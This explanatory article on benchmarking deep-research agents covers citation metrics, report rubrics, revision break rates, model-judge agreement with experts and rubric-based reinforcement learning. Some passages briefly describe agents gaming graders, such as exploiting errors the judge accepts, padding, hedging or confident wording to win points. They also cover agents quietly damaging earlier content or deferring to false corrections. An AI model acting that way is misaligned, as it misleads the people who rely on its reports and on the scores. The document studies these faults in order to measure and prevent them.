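A tester needs both numbers. If the agent had cited only the register, for the lighting date, its precision would have been 100 percent but its recall only 10 percent. An agent can improve recall by attaching several pages to every claim, since one of them may support it, but the pages that don't will lower its precision.

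DeepResearch Bench has a separate citation check. A model lists each cited statement with its web address, removes duplicates, and decides whether the page supports the statement. Du and colleagues report the share of cited statements that are supported, which is a form of precision, and the average number of supported statements per report. The lighthouse report would get 83 percent for the first measure and 5 for the second, and its four uncited claims would affect neither figure.

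A system can do well on one part of the benchmark and badly on the other. In the 2025 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had the highest citation accuracy, at 94 percent, and the lowest quality score, at 28.5. It averaged about 10 supported statements per report, while Gemini Deep Research averaged 111 with an accuracy of 81 percent. Meituan points out that longer reports tend to have more supported statements, and that the citation check doesn't establish whether a source is authoritative.

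The benchmark's headline score is the quality score alone. Du and colleagues also clean up citation formatting before the quality judge reads a report, because long or complicated citations distorted its scores. A high headline score is therefore weak evidence that the citations are good.

ScholarQA-CS2 puts citations in its main score, which is the plain average of four measures:

- Answer recall is the share of necessary points that the report covers. A model draws up the list of points for each question.
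- Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question.
- Citation precision counts citations that fully or partly support their claims.
- Citation recall counts only claims that their citations fully support.

If the lighthouse report covered 80 percent of the necessary points and 90 percent of its paragraphs were relevant, it would score about 76, the average of 80, 90, 83 and 50. Hwang and colleagues say they measure relevance because deep research agents go off topic more often than they invent things outright. The relevance measure also discourages an agent from padding a report to cover more points.

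### What counts as synthesis

Buyers often want an agent that can combine sources into a conclusion, but benchmarks define this skill in different ways:

| Benchmark | What it counts as synthesis |
|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | "Insight," judged by criteria that a model writes for each task |
| ResearchRubrics | Connecting information across sources or parts of the question, rather than listing it |
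| ScholarQA-CS2 | No separate measure |
| DeepResearch Bench II | "Analysis," meaning the required inferences drawn from the expert article |
| CompareDR | How well the report integrates its findings, and how much that helps to answer the question |
| DRBench Pro | No separate measure; it scores the breadth and depth of coverage |

None of these definitions requires the sources to disagree. Sharma and colleagues illustrate theirs with a request to summarize several studies of renewable energy, which a good answer would do by identifying the overall trends. An agent could do that by reporting what most of the studies found, without noticing that the only study that disagreed was the best designed.

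In DeepResearch Bench II, a criterion passes only if the report contains the required fact or inference, so an agent that reaches another sound conclusion gets no credit for it under that criterion. But the standard comes from somebody who researched the subject, and the judge has something definite to look for.

CompareDR is more flexible. In one of its examples, two reports assess Japan's market for elderly consumers. One estimates total demand under three scenarios, while the other divides older people into groups with different needs. Wu and colleagues want the judge to compare how useful the analyses are, since neither is the single right approach.

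### Scores in late 2026

Meituan tested its own agent, LongCat-DeepResearch, against three commercial products. They ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

| Benchmark and measure | Gemini | ChatGPT | Claude | LongCat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench, overall | 50.2 | 55.0 | 53.4 | 55.3 |
| Insight | 50.7 | 55.8 | 53.9 | 56.5 |
| DeepResearch Bench II, overall | 46.7 | 47.2 | 48.2 | 51.4 |
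| Information recall | 41.8 | 42.0 | 44.4 | 46.4 |
| Analysis | 51.3 | 52.3 | 51.2 | 60.7 |
| Presentation | 84.8 | 87.0 | 81.0 | 83.1 |
| ResearchRubrics, overall | 64.9 | 74.2 | 72.9 | 79.8 |
| Synthesis | 60.4 | 69.1 | 70.3 | 78.9 |
| Citation quality | 32.7 | 64.4 | 67.3 | 65.0 |

LongCat came first overall on all three, though its lead on DeepResearch Bench was only 0.3 points, and Meituan does not claim statistical significance. A leaderboard on Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* page lists a higher top score for that benchmark, 56.1 percent on 130 public tasks, possibly under different settings.

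DeepResearch Bench II has the most informative results because it scores information recall separately from presentation. All four agents met more than 80 percent of the presentation criteria but less than half of the recall criteria. A reader who judged these reports by their polish would badly overestimate how much of the expert's material they contained.

The program around the model makes a large difference to report scores, as it does to short-answer scores. An earlier LongCat model scored 33.1 on DeepResearch Bench II when it searched and then wrote the report in one go, and 48.7 in a system that planned the report, assigned its sections to separate agents and edited the result.

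Wu and colleagues, some of whom also work at Meituan, tested nine agents on CompareDR:

| Agent | Meeting the task's requirements | Evidence | Synthesis | Readability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research (GPT-6) | 93.1 | 86.1 | 73.7 | 72.4 | 83.1 |
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 93.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 | 66.6 | 82.6 |
| Kimi Researcher | 90.9 | 76.6 | 67.0 | 74.5 | 78.9 |
| Claude Research | 86.7 | 69.6 | 57.6 | 45.3 | 66.9 |
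| MiniMax Agent | 84.4 | 60.9 | 46.2 | 57.6 | 64.5 |
| GPT Researcher | 78.9 | 59.1 | 46.8 | 46.3 | 59.0 |
| DuMate Deep Research | 82.9 | 50.2 | 37.9 | 44.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 81.3 | 46.1 | 27.7 | 33.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 70.2 | 39.6 | 14.2 | 12.4 | 38.5 |

The total score is weighted 30 percent each for requirements and evidence, 20 percent for readability, and 10 percent each for reasoning (not in the table) and synthesis. LongCat's five-point lead over ChatGPT in synthesis therefore added only half a point to its total, while its deficit of nearly six points in readability subtracted more than a point.

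Eight of the nine agents scored at least 78 for meeting the task's requirements, but their synthesis scores ranged from 28 to 79. Some of that spread comes from the method, because comparing reports in pairs separates agents more sharply than scoring each report alone. Still, a buyer who checked only whether the reports met the requirements would miss most of the differences between these agents.

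### Revising a report after feedback

People who commission a report often ask for changes. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Mr Dre, a benchmark that tests whether agents can make those changes without damaging the rest of the report.

An agent writes a report, and a judge scores it on a rubric. A model playing the user then picks a criterion that the report missed and asks for it in ordinary language. In other versions of the test, the user asks for a change of format, or only tells the agent to reflect on its report and revise it. The judge scores the new draft and calculates two rates:

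- The incorporation rate is the share of requests that the agent carried out.
- The break rate is the share of criteria that the old draft had at least partly met and that got a lower verdict in the new one.

Suppose the user asks the lighthouse agent to explain why some sources say 1869. The new draft does so but leaves out the engineer's bridge. The incorporation rate is 100 percent, but the break rate is 50 percent, because the old draft had met or partly met two positive criteria, the lighting date and the bridge, and the bridge got worse. The score on the three positive criteria still rises from 65 to 70 percent, and the user might not notice the omission.

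Five agents produced these results, in percent, averaged over three sets of questions:

| Agent | Content requests carried out | Break rate, content request | Break rate, format request | Break rate, "reflect and revise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 93.6 | 29.7 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6 | 34.3 | 27.8 | 20.5 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0 | 38.6 | 23.9 | 8.5 |
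| Tongyi DeepResearch | 90.2 | 31.5 | 23.2 | 9.9 |
| DR Tulu | 90.3 | 23.5 | 14.0 | 11.4 |

The agents did nearly everything they were asked, but after a single request for more content, they damaged about a third of what they had already covered. They damaged about a fifth even when asked to change the format, which shouldn't affect the content.

Part of the break rate may be grading error, since a judge can grade unchanged text differently the second time, as Meituan notes about its own tests. But LangChain's agent had a break rate of 8.5 percent when told only to reflect, and 38.6 percent after a content request. Grading error should affect both figures about equally, so it can't explain most of the gap.

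Citations also got worse. When told to reflect, Perplexity's agent returned a report with no citations 68 percent of the time. Over several rounds, agents also undid earlier corrections. After three requests, Perplexity's agent had kept only 66 percent of the changes the user asked for.

Chen and colleagues tried handing the revision to a separate model that was good at following instructions. For OpenAI's agent, this reduced the break rate after content requests from 29.6 to 10.7 percent on a smaller set of questions. But the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell 30 points from the first draft, compared with 22 points when the agent revised its own work.

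These agents were fairly weak by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may revise more carefully. The test also assumes that the user is right, because every content request comes from the rubric. An agent that accepted all corrections, even false ones, would score just as well as one that checked them. A harder version could have the user insist on 1869 and check whether the agent defends the register's date.

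### Coverage and the three missing skills

The criteria in these benchmarks mostly reward coverage. None of the published breakdowns has a category for reconciling sources that disagree or for stating doubt, and none gives a separate count of criteria for preferring a better source. Criteria for individual questions may reward these skills, but the totals combine them with other things:

| Benchmark | Criteria mainly about coverage | Closest to the missing skills |
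|---|---|---|
| CompareDR | 669 of 1,099 (61%), on meeting the task's requirements | 144 (13%) on evidence, which combine source quality with support for claims; 67 (6%) on synthesis |
| ResearchRubrics | About 1,740 of 2,593 (67%), on points the user asked for or would expect | About 90 (3.5%) on references and 410 (16%) on synthesis |
| DRBench Pro | All 44,102, each on one relation between topics | No category |

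A category's share of the criteria doesn't always match its share of the score. In CompareDR, evidence makes up 13 percent of the criteria but 30 percent of the total mark. ResearchRubrics weights each criterion individually, so a category with few criteria usually has little effect on the score. Gemini scored only 32.7 on citation quality, but if citation criteria carry average weights, a perfect citation score would have raised its overall score by about 2.4 points.

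Other benchmarks show the same pattern. Hwang and colleagues compare the measures that 12 benchmarks use to grade research reports, and list fact checks, rubric coverage, answer quality, relevance, and citation precision and recall. None of these specifically measures how well a report handles conflicts, judges a source's reliability or expresses the right amount of doubt.

A few benchmarks come close to testing whether an agent can judge sources and be honest about uncertainty. RigorousBench compares a report's citations with a list of trustworthy links, according to *DEER* (2025). This rewards an agent for using approved sources but doesn't test whether the agent can judge an unfamiliar one. The web-address ratings in ICBCBench have the same limitation. In CompareDR's market example, a criterion can check whether a spending estimate states its assumptions, which is part of being honest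 about uncertainty.

ResearchRubrics takes off up to four points for sweeping, uncited claims about social media and mental health. This discourages one kind of overconfidence, but an agent can avoid the penalty by citing a poor source for the same claim.

Rewarding coverage makes sense because a report that leaves out the main facts is of little use, however carefully it weighs the rest. Coverage is also easier to grade than a statement of doubt, because the judge only has to check whether something is in the report, without assessing how strong the evidence is.

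But grading by coverage can reward longer reports. On the ResearchRubrics questions, Perplexity's first drafts in the Mr Dre test covered 71 percent of the weighted criteria, while the other agents' covered 59 to 62 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to length, since Perplexity's reports were about twice as long as the others and Mr Dre doesn't penalize length.

A designer who wants to reward the missing skills can write criteria for them. For the lighthouse, these could replace the two-point criterion about the guide's date:

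| Skill | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciling sources | Reports that the guide says 1869 and the register 1871, and explains the difference | +5 |
| Preferring the better source | Bases the lighting date on the register | +4 |
| Stating doubt | Describes the origin of the magazine's name as likely, not certain | +3 |
| Needless doubt (a fault) | Calls the lighting date uncertain even though the register settles it | −3 |

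The last criterion stops an agent from earning points by hedging everything. Suppose a report takes the year 1871 from a travel blog, describes the bridge fully, cites a source for every claim and meets none of the other criteria. It would get 8 of 10 points (80 percent) under the original rubric and 8 of 20 (40 percent) with the new criteria.

Such criteria take longer to write, because whoever writes them has to find the conflicting dates, trace them to their sources and decide how much doubt is reasonable. A model that lists the facts in an article can't produce such criteria unless the article's author has already done that work.

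## How to check that a report grader measures quality

A rubric can reward the right skills and still produce misleading scores if the model judge misapplies it. Researchers therefore test the grading method itself, usually against human experts, which they call meta-evaluation. To check a grader for the lighthouse reports, a tester could follow these steps:

1. Collect reports from several agents on the same questions.
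2. Ask at least two experts to judge each report without seeing the grader's scores or each other's judgments.
3. Measure how often the experts agree with each other.
4. Compare the grader with the experts on the ranking of whole systems, on single reports and on single criteria.

These comparisons can give very different results. A grader that marks half of an agent's reports too high and half too low may still get the agent's average right. A grader may also pick the same report as the experts because the writing is clear, when the experts picked it for its sources. Only a comparison on individual criteria would reveal the second problem.

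### Five experts and six systems

At the Allen Institute for AI, Hwang and colleagues made all of these comparisons for ScholarQA-CS2, which averages two measures of content and two of citations. They hired five annotators, four with expertise in computer science and one in mathematics, and used three settings:

- **Random questions.** The annotators read reports from three of six systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals by overall preference, with ties allowed. Each set of three took 45 to 50 minutes. The 200 sets gave 600 pairs of reports, and two annotators judged each pair.
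- **Near-experts.** Four annotators chose questions close to their own fields. They rated each report on the benchmark's four measures before ranking it, which gave 60 pairs.
- **Deep experts.** All five annotators wrote questions on subjects they knew intimately and judged the reports in the same way, which gave 75 pairs.

The table shows the results for random questions:

| Comparison | All pairs | Pairs on which the experts agreed |
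|---|---|---|
| Expert with expert | 55.0% | 100%, by definition |
| Grader with expert | 51.6% | 62.4% |
| Rank correlation across systems | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Rank correlation across single reports | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The grader agreed with the experts almost as often as they agreed with each other, but the experts were an unreliable standard, so this doesn't show that the grader is nearly as good as an expert. When both experts gave the same verdict, the grader gave a different one 38 percent of the time.

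The rank correlation is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, it is

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Six systems make 15 pairs. In the rankings published for the full data, the experts and the grader ordered 11 pairs the same way and 4 the opposite way, so tau is (11 − 4)/15, or 0.47, slightly above the headline figure of 0.40. Three of the four reversals involve Elicit, a research assistant that the grader ranked second and the experts fifth. Without Elicit, the headline correlation rises to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues had converted all the reports to one format to hide differences in style, and they suspect that this made Elicit's reports look worse to the experts.

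Changing the judge didn't help much. Across six runs with different models or settings, agreement with the experts ranged from 51.5 to 57.1 percent. The judges' scores correlated strongly with one another, so agreement among several models is weak evidence that they are right.

The study also shows why a tester should ask experts about each criterion directly. Near-experts' overall preferences matched the grader's coverage scores 25 percent of the time, while their ratings of coverage matched those scores 58 percent of the time.

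To test the grader's citation scores, 15 other researchers checked 80 claims that the grader had also checked. They agreed with it 69 percent of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In most of the disagreements, the grader had accepted a claim that the researcher rejected, so its citation scores are probably too high.

### Ties and close systems

Agreement figures depend heavily on how the tester counts ties. Suppose two experts judge ten pairs of lighthouse reports. They choose the same winner in five pairs and opposite winners in two. In the other three, one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Their agreement is 50 percent if those three count as disagreements, 65 percent if each counts as half an agreement, and 71 percent if the tester leaves them out.

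Hwang and colleagues counted such cases as disagreements. They say that giving them half credit would raise agreement between experts from 55.0 to 82.9 percent, but even half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5 percent. The 82.9 percent figure is consistent with full credit, which would mean that the experts chose opposite winners on only about 17 percent of pairs.

The grader also needs a rule for ties, because its numerical scores are rarely identical. Hwang and colleagues treated small differences as ties and set the cutoff so that the grader tied about as often as the experts. If the three possible verdicts were equally common, random guessing would match an expert about a third of the time, so 51.6 percent agreement is better than chance.

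The choice of systems makes an even larger difference:

| Systems compared | Expert with expert | Grader with expert |
|---|---|---|
| Two strong systems | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| Three strong systems | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| A strong, a middling and a weak system | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| A strong and a weak system | 73.1% | 83.7% |

A tester could almost double the grader's agreement with experts by choosing a pair of systems that is easier to tell apart. When two reports are about equally good, which one a reader prefers depends on what that reader values. One annotator's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to citations.

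### Near-experts and deep experts

The grader matched near-experts' overall preferences on 65.0 percent of pairs and deep experts' on 57.3 percent. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a model judge can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report, but can't yet replace a deep expert.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. With 60 and 75 pairs, the 95 percent interval for the difference is about plus or minus 16 points, and the questions also differed. On relevance, the grader actually agreed more with the deep experts.

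In a follow-up, annotators reviewed 151 disagreements with the grader about whether a passage was relevant. Near-experts were more likely to switch to the grader's answer, while deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective.

If the conclusion holds, it matters most for people who can't check a report themselves. They need a grader that detects the faults a specialist would, such as a missing study or an overstated claim. Agreement with near-experts doesn't show that a grader can do this, because near-experts may miss the same faults. A general historian might accept the date 1869 from a well-written lighthouse report, while a specialist would ask why the report never mentions the register.

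Even specialists are poor judges when they work without help. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from reports in their own fields. Hidden among these were 143 claims with known answers, 120 of which contained planted errors. The specialists judged 60.8 percent of the hidden claims correctly, which means they accepted at least 33 of the planted errors. Rejecting every hidden claim would have scored 84 percent.

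The specialists then reviewed verdicts and evidence from three successively stronger agents, and their accuracy rose to 90.9 percent. In the first of these rounds, they corrected 22.4 percent of the hidden claims and were misled on 2.8 percent. A tester can therefore get a better standard by giving experts evidence to examine, though the whole exercise took experts more than 400 hours.

### Agreement on other benchmarks

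Hwang and colleagues also collected the figures that other report benchmarks publish:

| Benchmark | Systems compared | Expert with expert | Grader with expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 6 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| OpenScholar | 3 | 68% | 50% |
| DeepResearch-ReportEval | 4 | Not given | 61.1% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 4 | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| ResearchQA | 3 | 84% | 75% |
| DeepResearchGym | 7 | κ = 0.87 | κ = 0.72 |

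ResearchQA's 75 percent doesn't show that its grader is better than ScholarQA-CS2's. ResearchQA compared half as many systems, and we have seen how much the choice of systems and the treatment of ties can change the result. The benchmarks also use different questions and experts.

DeepResearchGym's figures aren't percentages at all. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

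CompareDR, for example, reports 86.25 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.746, which implies that chance alone would produce about 46 percent.

The 86.25 percent agreement is the highest among these benchmarks, but it comes from 80 pairs of reports and one human reviewer, so nobody knows how often a second reviewer would have agreed. Wu and colleagues report that their grader missed all seven of the reviewer's ties but matched 69 of the other 73 verdicts. It agreed with the reviewer about which report had better evidence only 58.75 percent of the time. Asking the same model to compare the two full reports gave 83.75 percent overall agreement, two pairs fewer than the more elaborate grader.

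### Rubrics chosen by consensus

Expert judgments are expensive, so some designers use experts to validate a panel of model judges and then use the panel alone. Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for financial reports in *FinResearchBench II*. They took 104 questions from users of a financial research service, collected reports from ten products, and had language models turn the reports into 14,450 yes-or-no criteria.

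Three model judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) then checked every criterion against all ten reports on its question. A criterion had to pass two filters:

| Stage | Criteria left |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 14,450 |
| All three judges agree on every one of the ten reports | 3,687 |
| At least one report passes and at least one fails | 2,600 |

The first filter is strict. If the judges had an independent 85 percent chance of being unanimous on each report, a criterion would have a 20 percent chance (0.85¹⁰) of surviving. The second filter mostly removed criteria that every report met. On the final set, the best published product passed 58.6 percent of the criteria and the worst passed 22.2 percent.

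Three financial analysts with about ten years' experience judged 4,052 pairs of a criterion and a report to validate the panel of model judges. The model judges were unanimous on 3,436 pairs, and the analysts were also unanimous on 2,867 of those. On those 2,867 pairs, the two groups gave the same verdict 98.67 percent of the time.

This figure leaves out the cases that divided the analysts. The analysts unanimously confirmed about 82 percent of the panel's unanimous verdicts, and split on nearly all the rest. The two groups' majority verdicts matched in 90.4 percent of all 4,052 cases. This agreement is still good evidence that the panel can tell whether a report meets a criterion.

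Passing both filters doesn't show that a criterion is right. If several lighthouse reports copied the wrong date from the visitors' guide, "gives 1869 as the year of first lighting" could become a criterion. Judges would easily agree on which reports met it, and it would pass both filters. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that "gold" in their benchmark means reproducible and informative, not independently proven correct. The filters may also remove criteria that require judgment, such as whether a report expresses the right amount of doubt, because judges are more likely to disagree about them.

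The ranking of products was at least stable. Removing any one judge, or choosing the criteria using only seven of the ten products, barely changed it.

### Planting faults in reports

A tester can also check a grader by damaging a report in a known way and seeing whether its score falls, which doesn't require asking experts which report they prefer. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) made 200 pairs, each containing an original report and a damaged copy. A model edited one passage in each copy to add a single fault, such as an invented fact, a citation that doesn't support its claim, or a contradiction. Two annotators confirmed that the fault was there and that the original passage didn't have it.

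The judge scored each version separately and succeeded if it gave the original a higher score. The best judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded on 47.5 percent of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 35.0 percent. Equal scores counted as failures, and a small fault may not change a score on a five-point scale, so these figures don't mean that the judges did worse than a coin toss. But a grader that gives a sound report and a damaged one the same score doesn't reward an agent for avoiding the fault.

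When GPT-5.4 judged a passage instead of the whole report, its success rate rose from 38.0 to 55.3 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 32.5 to 56.9 percent. A grader that works this way has to check every passage, which takes more work, and it may miss faults that only show up across the whole report, such as drifting off topic.

Wu and colleagues tested improvements as well as damage. They made three revisions of each of 40 reports, one better, one worse and one equally good, and human reviewers confirmed the direction of each change:

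| Grader | Improvements recognized | Damage recognized | Equal quality recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompareDR's full method | 32 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 26 of 39 |
| Same criteria, with each report scored alone | 6 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 29 of 39 |
| DeepResearch Bench's method | 12 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 17 of 39 |

CompareDR's method agreed with the human reviewer on 86 percent of ordinary pairs but detected less than half of the damage. The two tests used different judge models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but high agreement on ordinary reports doesn't guarantee that a grader will detect when a report gets worse. Wu and colleagues also chose the cutoffs for "equal quality" on these same reports, which inflates the results of all three methods.

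Scoring reports one at a time seems to be a large part of why graders misjudge quality. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), judges chose the better of two reports about 25 percentage points more often when they saw both together than when they scored each alone. When scoring reports alone, they gave so many scores of 80 or 85 that reports of different quality often tied. But when judges compared reports, changing the order changed their accuracy by up to 7 points.

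A better-known worry is that graders reward padding. *RubricAtlas* (2026) tested this by adding 40 percent more text, either irrelevant or repeated, to 30 reports. Neither kind raised scores detectably, although the test was too small to rule out a gain of up to about 3 points. Deleting the material that answered a particular question cut the score for that question from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with another. This grader therefore responded much more to content than to length.

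False confidence is harder for judges to detect. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) edited scientific claims and asked seven judges whether each claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the style. Others widened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins, or made it more certain, such as by removing "may."

The researchers set each judge's cutoff so that at least 90 percent of the harmless edits left its verdict unchanged. At that setting, only 32 percent of the edits that changed the claim also changed the verdict. The judges missed edits that added certainty more often than edits that broadened the claim's scope. The test used single claims rather than full reports, but a grading criterion about doubt relies on the same skill, because a judge that overlooks the removal of "may" can't reliably reward an agent for including it.

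A report can also win a comparison because its wording is more confident. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one candidate more assertive shifted verdicts by 8 to 14 percentage points under one judging procedure, but by no more than 2 points under another. A tester should therefore repeat this check whenever the judge's instructions change.

A planted-fault test should report each kind of error separately. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that accepted 10.4 percent of the elements missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1 percent of those present. Five of the judge's 130 checklist lines produced 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those lines could remove many of the errors.

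### What a level of agreement permits

A grader needs the least agreement when it is used to rank systems, because random errors partly cancel out over many questions. Suppose a grader picks the better of two reports 60 percent of the time, and one system writes the better report on all 100 questions. If the errors are independent, the grader has about a 97 percent chance of picking that system's report on most questions. If the system is better on only 70 of the questions, the chance falls to about 76 percent.

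Agreement of 50 to 60 percent on single pairs can therefore be enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, but not to rank systems of similar quality. Adding questions won't correct a consistent bias, such as the one that may have affected Elicit. Before trusting a ranking, a buyer should check whether the grader's judgments of any particular system consistently differ from the experts'.

The same level of agreement is far too low for grading one report, because there are no other questions to cancel out an error. The ScholarQA-CS2 grader's overall score has a correlation of 0.25 across single reports, so it is weak evidence that one report is better than another. Verdicts on single criteria can be more useful if experts have checked those criteria on similar reports. FinResearchBench II's panel meets that standard for financial reports, but only for judging whether a report meets a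 criterion. If a decision depends on the report, somebody still has to check its main claims against their sources.

Training requires an even more precise grader, because GRPO compares attempts by the same agent, which are likely to be closer in quality than reports from different systems. When Hwang and colleagues compared two strong systems, the grader agreed with experts on only 43.4 percent of pairs. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so a report that scores 85 by chance when seven others score 80 is reinforced as strongly as the only correct answer in a group of eight.

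An agent in training can learn to exploit whatever the grader wrongly accepts, so a low average error rate isn't enough. Before using a grader as a reward, a developer should plant faults in the agent's own reports, including invented citations and unjustified certainty, and confirm that each kind lowers the score. The developer should repeat the test during training because the agent's reports will change.

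## How to train on graded reports, and how that compares with short answers

Because report graders are unreliable, a developer might prefer to train an agent on short answers and hope that its skills carry over to reports. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, tested several open agents trained this way. They gave each agent the official instructions for four report benchmarks and compared the results with those of DR Tulu, an agent they had trained on reports.

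The benchmarks were ScholarQA-CS2, DeepResearch Bench, HealthBench (medical questions) and ResearchQA (questions from many academic fields). The table's last column leaves out ScholarQA-CS2, for a reason explained below.

| Agent | Parameters | Average score | Average without ScholarQA-CS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 7 billion | 14.9 | 12.4 |
| WebExplorer | 8 billion | 44.4 | 45.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 30 billion | 50.0 | 51.2 |
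| Untrained Qwen3-8B, simple retrieval | 8 billion | 36.5 | 35.3 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, DR Tulu's tools | 8 billion | 31.9 | 23.5 |
| DR Tulu, after imitation learning | 8 billion | 53.9 | 48.5 |
| DR Tulu, after reinforcement learning | 8 billion | 65.6 | 58.0 |

Search-R1's low score is weak evidence against short-answer training for reports, because the agent started from an older model. Qwen3-8B, the model behind DR Tulu, scored more than twice as high before any research training. Search-R1 had also learned to end every attempt with a brief answer, so it may have had trouble writing a long report at all.

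Citations distort the comparison too. Two of the four measures in ScholarQA-CS2 assess citations, and none of the open rivals produced any, so they could score at most 50. Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch scored 46.5. Without this benchmark, DR Tulu's lead over Tongyi shrinks from 15.6 points to 6.8. Users have good reason to want citations, but an agent that never learned to write them isn't necessarily bad at research.

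WebExplorer suggests that short-answer training carries over to some extent. On the three remaining benchmarks, its trained model scored 10 to 22 points higher than the untrained model of the same size, depending on how the untrained model searched.

### What happens when one kind of example is missing

Shao and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, changing only the training examples and keeping the same model and tools. In the first stage of DR Tulu's training, Qwen3-8B learned to imitate 16,000 attempts by GPT-5, some of which ended in reports and others in short answers. The team then repeated this stage with only one kind of example.

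The agent did much worse on every report benchmark when it was trained without the reports. Leaving out the short answers hardly changed its report scores but made it noticeably worse on short-answer questions, especially those in 2Wiki, which combine facts from different Wikipedia articles.

Reports also required fewer examples. Training on 5 percent of the data produced a large improvement on the report benchmarks, and using more than half added little. On 2Wiki, the agent kept improving up to the full set.

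This is good evidence that imitating short-answer research doesn't teach an agent to produce good reports. Some of the loss may come from format, since the agent trained without report examples had no long reports to copy. The test covers only imitation, so it doesn't show how well reinforcement learning on short answers would carry over to reports.

There is some evidence of carry-over in the other direction. DR Tulu's reinforcement learning used only questions that call for reports, but its short-answer scores rose as well:

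| Questions | Untrained, with DR Tulu's tools | After imitation | After reinforcement learning on reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 70.5% | 75.5% | 75.9% |
| 2Wiki | 44.0% | 66.5% | 68.9% |
| WebWalkerQA | 27.9% | 31.9% | 39.0% |
| Average | 47.5% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

The agent had already practiced short answers during imitation, so training on reports improved an existing skill. Most of the gain came from WebWalkerQA, where agents must click through websites to find the answer. The small gains on SimpleQA and 2Wiki could be due to chance, because with 1,000 questions from each, the interval for a difference between two scores is about ±4 points.

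### A rubric that changes during training

A fixed rubric becomes less useful as an agent improves, because more and more reports meet the same criteria. DR Tulu's training method, reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics, therefore keeps adding and removing criteria:

1. Before training, a program searches the web for each question. GPT-4.1 reads the results and writes a first set of criteria, which remain in use throughout.
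2. At each training step, the agent makes several attempts at the question.
3. GPT-4.1 reads all the attempts, including the search results, and writes new criteria. Positive ones reward useful facts or strengths that the rubric doesn't yet cover. Negative ones penalize faults that several attempts share.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades every report on every criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1. The weighted total is the main part of the reward.
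5. A program deletes any added criterion on which all the reports got the same grade. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their grades and keeps only the highest.

GPT-4.1 can therefore use information that the agent did not have in any single attempt. If the agent finds the authority's register in one attempt at the lighthouse question and the visitors' guide in another, GPT-4.1 has both dates and can write a criterion about the conflict.

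But the last step may remove that criterion. Suppose the agent writes eight reports, and the rubric has room for two added criteria:

| Added criterion | Reports that meet it | Standard deviation | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 1871 as the year of first lighting | 8 | 0.00 | No |
| Describes the bridge lost to a flood | 4 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Copies whole sentences from its sources (a fault) | 2 | 0.43 | Yes |
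| Explains why the guide gives 1869 | 1 | 0.33 | No |

Removing the criterion that all eight reports meet does no harm at this step, because GRPO only responds to differences between attempts. However, the ranking favors criteria that divide the reports evenly, so a criterion for an uncommon skill can be dropped in favor of one for a common skill. A skill that appears in none of the reports may never get its own criterion, since GPT-4.1 bases the positive criteria on their contents. A developer who wants to reward careful handling of conflicts could avoid both problems by adding a criterion for it to the permanent set.

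Evolving rubrics helped a little. When Shao and colleagues used only the first set of criteria, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap grew as training went on. Both versions did better than training on random rewards, so the agent was learning something from the grades.

### One rubric for every question

Writing criteria for each question takes work, so a developer might prefer to give the judge one general rubric. Shao and colleagues compared this with two kinds of question-specific rubric. They trained an early version of DR Tulu for 500 steps with each, and did not let any of the rubrics evolve:

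| Training | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 |
| One general rubric | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 |
| Criteria written from memory | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 |
| Criteria written after a search | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 |

The general rubric raised the ScholarQA-CS2 score by 7 points and lowered the other three. A developer who tested only on ScholarQA-CS2 would have called the rubric a success, even though the average of all four scores barely changed.

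Criteria written after a search had the best average, 56.7, compared with 55.6 for criteria written from memory. *Deep Research as Rubric* (Mei et al.) argues that a model should research a question before it writes the criteria. This result gives that argument some support, but the difference is small and comes from single runs.

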